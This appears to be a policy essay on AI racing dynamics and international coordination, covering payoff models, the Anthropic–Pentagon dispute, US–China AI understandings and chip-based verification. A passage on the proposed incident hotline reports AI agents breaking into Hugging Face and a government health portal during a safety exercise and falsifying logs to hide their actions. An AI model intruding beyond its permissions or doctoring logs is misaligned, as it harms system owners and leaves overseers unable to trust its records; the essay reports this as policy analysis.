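- **Shared upside.** It gains a lot if everyone is careful.
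- **Low exposure.** It loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- **Low advantage.** It gains little by being careless while the others are careful.
- **Shared downside.** It does badly if everyone is careless.

The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the games above. In the stag hunt, improving any one of them by half a point lowers the confidence a side needs in the other's restraint from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change is too small to make restraint worthwhile, however much the sides trust each other.

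Markets, courts and regulators can change these payoffs. If customers pay more for safe products, a careful company is at less of a disadvantage. Liability reduces the advantage of neglecting safety, and fines reduce it further. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are the most plausible reason that drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not usually compete by making their medicines less safe.

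They thought the same pressures were weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and a company can often move to a country with looser rules. But they acknowledged that arriving first may not be much of an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that would give companies less reason to race.

Companies sometimes regulate themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry has an organisation that inspects power plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because the nuclear organisation has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Voluntary cooperation may work best when someone outside the industry can enforce it.

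### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

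A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose five teams have full enmity, *µ* is 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each has a one in five chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.005. If everyone's safety is 0.4, this is worth 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 to the team. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, which costs 0.002. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no team wants to change. In general, the teams settle at

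*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, the chance of disaster is 60%.

The next table uses the model's formulas to show how the chance changes, keeping *µ* at 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
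| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this model. More surprisingly, when everyone knows who is ahead, a leader with a narrow margin has to be reckless to stay ahead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by dropping just below 0.2. With full enmity, the second team prefers that small chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3.

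Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful while weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At half enmity and *µ* = 4, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In the model, if one of the five teams with safety levels of 0.4 chooses complete safety while the others carry on as before, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. If the team instead left the race publicly and the other four adjusted to having one fewer competitor, the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. If all five chose complete safety, it would be zero.

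These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner and counts only the winner's precautions. A real company could also publish a safety method that its competitors adopt, or persuade a legislature to regulate them all. The finding about information is still useful for designing inspections, because it concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas assurance requires knowing how careful the rival is being. An inspector who could confirm a rival's precautions without revealing how close it was to success would provide that assurance with less of the danger.

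### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how much one company's restraint can achieve in practice. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

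In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept pace with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

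Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, not "unelected tech executives". DW also quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that it had no interest in either of the things Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

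At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use a law on defence production to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In an internal memo, Amodei called that agreement's reported safeguards "safety theater".

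Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the court noted that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut it down. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation.

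The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but ruled that its motives did not matter (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

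Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It could evidently afford the loss, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, more than any company before it, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might not have survived.

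By refusing, Anthropic kept its two limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But this did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. If the Pentagon never wanted the two uses, Anthropic may have prevented nothing in practice, although its terms would also have bound a later government with different aims.

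The dispute may also have made restraint harder for other suppliers, who could see that the government had lowered the payoff for restraining alone. If every supplier had insisted on the same limits, Hegseth could not have pointed to alternatives. But a joint refusal would have strengthened his complaint that companies were deciding military policy.

A law passed by Congress banning the two uses would avoid both problems. It would apply whichever company supplied the model, and elected representatives would have made the decision. Amodei has called for regulation that covers all leading American AI companies. Competing companies may therefore have to act together to achieve restraint that their government could impose with one decision. The government might still hesitate to ban autonomous weapons if it expected a rival state to use them.

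### Where acting alone works

The clearest case is a survivable nuclear force. A state that makes its submarines harder to find is safer whether or not its rival does anything. In the stag hunt, suppose that better protection raises the value of restraining alone from 1 to 2.2. Restraint is then the better choice even if the rival races, because racing too would yield only 2, so the state no longer needs assurance that its rival will hold back. Making the submarines harder to find also gives both sides less reason to strike first.

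A state does not have to match its rival to be safe. China deters the United States with only 16% as many warheads, according to an essay in AI Frontiers. The essay argues that leaders think about AI very differently and treat falling behind as a total loss. Protecting weapons and computer networks may give them enough security to stop racing, but only if they are wrong about that.

A state can also adopt launch on warning without anyone's agreement, but this shifts some of the danger to others. A state that wants to reduce the overall risk should therefore prefer weapons that can survive an attack.

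**Fail-safe reviews** are independent, periodic checks of how well a state's nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The nonprofit wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct new reviews that account for AI. These reviews would have to cover intelligence analysis and targeting as well as launch systems.

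One state's review helps even if its rival does nothing. Suppose two states each have a 1% chance per year of launching by mistake. If one cuts its own chance to 0.1%, the chance that either launches falls from about 2% to 1.1%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the rival's systems, but the rival has its own reason to fix them, since accident-prone weapons give it no advantage. Careful AI developers have a harder choice, because their precautions may make them lose the race.

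**Human control of nuclear weapons** is another safeguard that a state can adopt alone. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year calls for keeping a person involved in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. The United States gives up little, because a machine that could launch by itself would add little to a force that can survive an attack. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did, might be less willing to adopt the safeguard. The safeguard also does nothing about false warnings, and a later Congress could change the law.

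**Domestic institutions** can deal with many of the dangers to democracy, such as swamped agencies and unchecked software, without help from abroad. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest practical obstacle to changing incentives within a country is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. A government can fix this itself. Rules for AI companies are harder because companies may move or threaten to. However, governments have sometimes responded to competition for companies by agreeing on stricter standards.

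### Which dangers need joint action

The dangers fall along a range, from those that one institution can handle to those that no state can remove alone.

| Danger | What one actor can do | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written messages swamp an agency | Sort them by content, check identities or use citizen panels | Very little |
| Officials rely on software that nobody can check | Test it, preserve appeals and keep skilled staff | Little, though small governments may need to bargain with suppliers together |
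| A state launches by mistake | Review its systems and build forces that can wait | The rival's own warning systems |
| Nuclear forces become easier to find | Hide, move or protect them | Limits on the sensors and missile defences that threaten them |
| Companies cut testing or drop limits to keep customers | A company can do little, but a legislature can bind all its competitors at home | Rules for foreign companies |
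| AI replaces the workers and soldiers governments depend on | Keep people in key posts and tax AI | Restraint by rivals, if automation gives them a large advantage |
| States race for a decisive lead in AI | Protect weapons and networks, so that a rival's lead is worth less | Limits that both sides accept |

Two features move a danger towards the bottom of the table: a careful actor loses ground to a careless one, and no authority stands above the competitors. Election campaigns that use persuasive chatbots have only the first, because parties compete but a national law can bind them all. A mistaken nuclear launch has only the second, because a state gains by repairing its warning system even though no world government can order it to. A race between states for a decisive lead has both.

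A danger's place in the table can change. If submarines became easy to track and no countermeasure worked, a nuclear state could no longer protect itself and would need its rival to accept limits. A race for AI could become less dangerous if countries learned from experience that a lead of several months brought little military power. A country would then gain less by racing while its rival held back, and it might no longer need the power to punish a violation, only good evidence of its rival's restraint.

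## Can rivals make agreements that hold?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that an agreement on AI between rivals would need a shared definition of the problem, clear limits, monitoring and credible penalties. Each depends on the others, because inspectors cannot enforce a rule that two governments interpret differently, and penalties deter nobody if cheating stays hidden. How much monitoring and punishment an agreement needs depends on what a party could gain by cheating. A driver gains nothing by breaking an agreement to keep to the right, but a country that secretly built a war-winning weapon could gain a great deal.

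### Why earlier agreements held or failed

Three precedents met these conditions in different ways. New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972–2002) | Montreal Protocol (since 1987) | New START (2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared problem | Missile defences would push both sides to build more missiles | Some industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer | Neither side wanted the other's arsenal to grow unchecked |
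| Lines | Two defended sites per country, later one, with 100 interceptors each | A dated phase-out schedule for each chemical | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers per country |
| Monitoring | Satellites | National reports and air samples | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |
| Penalty | The other side could build more missiles or defences | Limits on trade with countries outside the protocol | The other side could deploy more warheads |

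The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years mainly because extra missiles could overwhelm the defences of the time, so neither superpower thought it was giving up much. Monitoring also worked. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The radar took years to build, which gave the United States time to protest before it came into use, whereas a state might be able to break an AI agreement in minutes by copying a file.

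New technology strained the treaty's definitions. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed the text let it develop and test space-based defences using new technologies such as lasers, but many senators disagreed. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, so it ended without anyone having to cheat. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and no longer thought a 1972 deal with Moscow served American interests. AI changes much faster than missile defence, so a government might change its mind about an AI agreement sooner.

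The Montreal Protocol has lasted partly because many countries had good reason to comply whatever others did. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that controlling ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money to pay for substitutes.

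Cheating on the Montreal Protocol can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers. AI development leaves no such trace. The incentives also differ, because a country that secretly kept developing AI might gain power over its rivals, which no country does by thinning the ozone layer.

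New START had the most thorough monitoring of the three. American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The two countries had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to prolonging the limits: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American doubts that the US arsenal was large enough now that China was expanding its own. An agreement on AI between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

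Both arms treaties ended because governments no longer thought the limits were worth keeping or let other disputes interfere, not because satellites or inspectors missed a violation. Strict limits on AI would need good monitoring, but monitoring alone would not preserve them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese presidents have reached three understandings on AI since 2024, none of which is a treaty.

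| When and where | What they agreed | By whose account | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | What counts as human control |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents to report, and how much to tell |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | A person should be involved in any major military operation | The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent | Which operations are "major", and what the person must do |

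The first understanding took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers it in one sentence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that China's official summary included the same point, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

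Little happened for about 18 months. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS found that no discussions had followed by early May 2026. The two leaders agreed to start an official dialogue in Beijing later that month, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

In September they named the dialogue and added the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's brief announcement, which set a date for the next exchange of views but not for opening the channel. According to CBS News, China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. About six weeks later, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according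 to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The Shenzhen understanding is the least certain of the three, because Bessent described it in two ways in one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

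China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

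On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The words come from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, that statement helped prepare for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole category of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. Five nuclear powers repeated the words in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and no treaty followed. Declarations like this seem to help when leaders already want to negotiate.

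None of the AI understandings includes monitoring or penalties, and only the nuclear pledge sets a limit that most people would recognise. That pledge may hold anyway, since a state with survivable weapons has little reason to break it. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to sustain because weapons that act without waiting for a person may win battles, which gives each side more reason to interpret the word "major" narrowly.

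### Would a hotline work?

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the incident channel with confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. Washington and Moscow used their 1963 hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. They later added centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 extended their use to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

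The two governments would first have to learn about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says each country would need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need technical staff. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger for a notification. Such break-ins have already happened within and between friendly countries. VOA describes nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and an OpenAI agent that Australia said had breached a government health data portal.

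In the Hugging Face case, the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Falsified logs would be a serious problem for a hotline. A government that calls its rival to report an accident has to be believed, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would tell the same story. Genuine logs could help the rival tell the two apart, but not if the AI had altered them. The caller might have to make a sacrifice to prove its account, such as shutting down the system while the rival watched.

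A communication channel also works only if someone answers. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks Chinese officials don't want to talk until their top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An AI-driven cyberattack on a warning system might leave only minutes to respond. A channel is therefore more likely to help with slower incidents, such as a malfunction that shuts down a hospital, unless both countries' leaders authorise their staff in advance to share basic facts.

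### Where to draw red lines

The most detailed proposals come from unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave an American and a Chinese view. Sisson proposes that only people be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or other vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

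Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggested a different rule in an earlier exchange, begun by Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Both countries would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This rule is easier to check than Sisson's or Jiang's, which depend on whether a person in the other capital ordered the attack. A country that discovers an intruder in its warning network may never learn that. Under Kahl's rule, it would still have to show that the intruder used AI. A ban on all cyber operations against nuclear command, whether carried out by people or AI, would leave the least to argue about.

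Kahl also proposes that the two countries give advance notice of drone swarm exercises and agree on ways to confirm that an official message is genuine. Without such checks, a third party might fake a call from one government to the other.

No one can check a pledge of human control until the term is defined. Jiang warns that the two countries could use identical words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that the lack of shared definitions is holding back common standards. If an officer has to approve 100 targets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, two governments could reasonably disagree about whether the officer or the software is deciding. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, says that in many systems the person's role is only formal approval. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have begun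 with terminology. They saw a need for parallel American and Chinese glossaries, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* supplies the American definitions.

*Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, came out of a July 2026 assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Vatican. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also urges states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, and asks governments and companies to use shared verification to make a coordinated slowdown possible. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

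The declaration does not define "reckless", so a government that used AI to analyse radar signals could sign such a treaty and insist that its own system was careful. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests rules that would require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent auditors to check their practice, and engineers to build in automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

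Experts who support talks disagree about how much to attempt. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Triolo would settle for a way to manage crises. The Center for American Progress proposes something in between, with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and an agreed definition of the kind of threat that would lead both countries to slow down later. This spares both sides from slowing down now, but each would be tempted to deny that the threat had arrived.

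### Agreements among many countries

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company can therefore test less than its competitors by not signing, or by signing and deciding that testing is not appropriate. The alerts look more useful, because a company loses less by warning others of a danger than by delaying a product to test it.

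Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN cannot impose such a framework on China or the United States, which both have a veto in the Security Council, but it may have more success in establishing a shared definition of the problem. The Rome Declaration supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which could play the role that scientific assessments played for the Montreal Protocol, although AI risks are harder to measure than the ozone hole.

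The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only binding treaty among these efforts, and the effort that deals most directly with democracy. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must take measures to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including independent courts. They must also try to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

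The convention leaves each government to choose those measures, and gives it some freedom over how to apply them to private companies. It does not cover national defence. Members report to one another on what they have done, but no international court can fine a government that does too little. The convention is very weak by the standard of an arms treaty. That matters less here because countries can deal with most of the dangers to democracy at home, but the convention would do little to stop a government that wanted to manipulate its own voters.

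### How inspectors could check

Training an advanced AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can see the buildings, and few companies can make the chips. Most proposals for verification therefore start with hardware. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, described how inspectors might enforce rules on large training runs. In simplified form:

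1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips, starting at the factory.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. This is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes, but does not reveal the model.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer provides a record of its training runs, and inspectors repeat small parts of them to see whether they produce the same fingerprints.

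Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of these is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the run used only 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000. But no sample would include chips that a country had smuggled in or made secretly. Finding those would depend on factory records, spies and data on electricity use.

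A chip could also show roughly where it is by replying to a coded message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds cannot be more than 500 km away. Another control, studied by researchers at RAND, would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The owner could still run existing models on these chips but would struggle to train a very large one.

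These methods need hardware that both sides trust and neither can tamper with. China would suspect Washington of spying through American chips, and the United States would doubt fingerprints from Chinese-designed chips. American export controls make this harder. Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to build its own, so a system built into American chips would cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing.

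Rules based on the number of chips also become less effective over time. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that, because of better algorithms, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. A limit that once affected only the largest companies would then have to cover many ordinary data centres.

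Finished software is harder to control than chips or missiles. Unlike a warhead, a model can be in a thousand places an hour after someone steals or copies it. Kahl adds that the same software may run on military and civilian networks, and that a drone with AI looks just like one without it. An inspector could take the drone apart and read its code, but its owner could install a different version the next day.

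Inspecting the code would also create a security risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often reveals things that help a rival attack. Letting Chinese inspectors study American nuclear command systems to confirm that a person makes the launch decision would show them where those systems are weak. That makes human control of launch decisions, the first rule the two countries agreed on, among the hardest to verify.

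| Rule | Evidence a rival could collect | What a state might gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any nuclear launch | Almost none | Little, if its weapons can survive an attack |
| No cyberattacks on nuclear command | Intrusions that the victim notices | A large advantage if war comes |
| Report serious AI accidents | Damage outside the country where they began | It avoids embarrassment and keeps secrets |
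| No training run above a set size | Chips, electricity use and fingerprints | Possibly a decisive lead |

Limits on training are the easiest of these to monitor with physical evidence, but they also offer the largest reward for cheating, so the monitoring would have to be very good. The nuclear pledge needs less monitoring. Perry World House thinks people often overstate the technical obstacles. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, which gives negotiators time, and commercial AI already has partly public testing standards that an agreement could refer to. The argument from slow adoption is more convincing for warning systems and aircraft than for hacking tools.

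### What a leader could gain

Trump objects that limits make the country in front give up more than it gets. He is right about some agreements. Suppose that leadership in AI is worth 100 in total, and that a race for it carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both the United States and China with nothing. If there is no disaster, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China has 20%. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 to the United States and 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 to China.

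If an agreement removed the danger, the two countries could share the full 100. An equal split would give the United States 50, less than the 64 it expects from racing. But any split that gave the United States more than 64 and China more than 16, such as 75 to 25, would leave both better off. The leader can therefore gain by agreeing if the terms reflect its lead. In practice, it might keep more computing power than its rival or receive inspections earlier.

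A deal can benefit both sides only because they share the danger of racing. If American leaders think the risk of disaster is zero, they expect 80 from racing and China expects 20, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Trump dismisses such dangers, so his refusal is consistent with his beliefs. Too much confidence on both sides also rules out a deal. If China thought its chance of winning was 50% rather than 20%, it would want at least 40. Added to the 64 that the United States expects, that makes 104, more than the 100 available. McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks.

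States have sometimes accepted unequal limits. In 1922 Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had, partly because the Americans promised not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. The limits lasted until Japan left the treaty in 1936. China shows no sign of accepting such terms. It refuses three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Unequal terms also have to survive changes in power, since a country that catches up will want a larger share. Good monitoring would help by showing each side early that the other was preparing to exceed the limits. The two sides could monitor each other, without the world authority that opponents of coordination fear.

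A country that leads in AI has less to lose from agreements that do not limit its lead. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". An incident channel may help the leader more than its rival, because the country with the most capable AI agents is likely to have the first serious accidents with them. Both of the break-ins that VOA describes involved OpenAI's systems. If an American agent got into a Chinese power grid, the United States would need China to believe it was a mistake.

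A government that thinks its lead is shrinking would also do better to negotiate now than to wait. If the American chance of winning fell from 80% to 60%, racing would be worth 48 to the United States instead of 64, and China would expect better terms. A government that expects to pull further ahead has reason to put off talks.
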